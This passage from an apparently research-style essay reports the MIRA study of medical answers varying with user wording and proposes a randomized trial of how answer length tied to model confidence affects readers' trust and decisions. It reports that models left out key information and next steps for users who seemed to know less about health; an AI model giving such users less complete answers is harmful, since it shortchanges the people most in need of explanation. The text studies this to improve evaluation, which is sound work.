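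People who speak the same language can also get different answers. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned 60 low-risk medical questions into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese, changing the wording but not the information the user needed, and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the wording suggested that the user knew little about health, and so most needed an explanation, the answers left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Adding an instruction to keep the medical content the same for everyone reduced the omissions for most models, by about 8 per cent for Claude. The models may have been simplifying their answers rather than reacting to doubt.

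For each test, an auditor should report results by language, subject and wording, and ask the same question in each version. If unsure answers are shorter only in some languages, an average over all users could hide this.

### A trial of the three policies

No experiment has yet compared the three policies on readers. A good trial would use one model and one set of 200 questions, with the same conclusions and the same hedges for everyone, so that only the explanations differ. The researchers would write a 20-word, a 70-word and a 120-word version of each answer and choose questions so that the model is unsure of half of them. They would then assign readers at random to these groups:

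- *Shorten when unsure:* 120 words when the model is sure and 20 when it is not.
- *Lengthen when unsure, one-sided:* 20 words when it is sure and 120 when it is not, with the extra words supporting the answer.
- *Lengthen when unsure, with alternatives:* the same lengths, but the extra words give other possible answers and ways to check.
- *Confidence-independent length:* 70 words every time.

Every group reads an average of 70 words per answer, so the total amount of text cannot explain a difference between groups. Splitting the lengthening policy in two matters because one-sided and two-sided explanations had different effects in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. The assistant is unsure in half of its answers, which is more often than most users would encounter, so the researchers should also weight the results to match a realistic mix.

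For each answer, the reader would estimate the probability that it is right, then either act on it or look up the correct answer. Acting on a right answer could earn 1 point and acting on a wrong one lose 2, while looking it up would always earn 0.5. A reader should then look up any answer with less than an 83 per cent chance of being right, since

$$p - 2(1-p) > 0.5 \quad \text{when} \quad p > 0.83$$

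The option to look things up is important because participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had nothing better to replace the answers they doubted.

The researchers would record calibration error, discrimination, points, time and satisfaction. They need to measure discrimination because a group can improve its calibration just by trusting every answer less. They also need to ask about satisfaction separately from trust. Palod and colleagues asked people to rate statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a seven-point scale, but high trust is a bad sign if the answers are wrong. If discrimination varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 100 readers per group would give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 between two groups.

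The results would favour shortening if its readers earned the most points, or as many as the others in less time, without losing more on confident mistakes. They would favour lengthening if its readers looked up more of the wrong answers but no more of the right ones. If only the version with alternatives had this effect, developers should add alternatives and checks rather than longer defences of the answer. If all the groups earned about the same, it would be sensible to keep length independent of confidence, because users would get the explanations they ask for and would already know from the hedge that the assistant is unsure. If readers liked one policy most but earned fewer points with it, training on user ratings could push assistants towards a less helpful policy.

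A single session might miss how people adapt to a policy, so participants should return for several sessions and learn after each answer whether it was right. In the last session, every group would see the same new answers at random lengths. If the shortening group then trusted short answers less than the lengthening groups did, its members would have learned to read length as a signal. That habit could help them while the policy lasts, but it would mislead them when they switched to another assistant or when a confident mistake came with a long explanation. Telling half of each group about the policy at the start would show whether announcing it makes the signal more useful or only makes people rely on it sooner.
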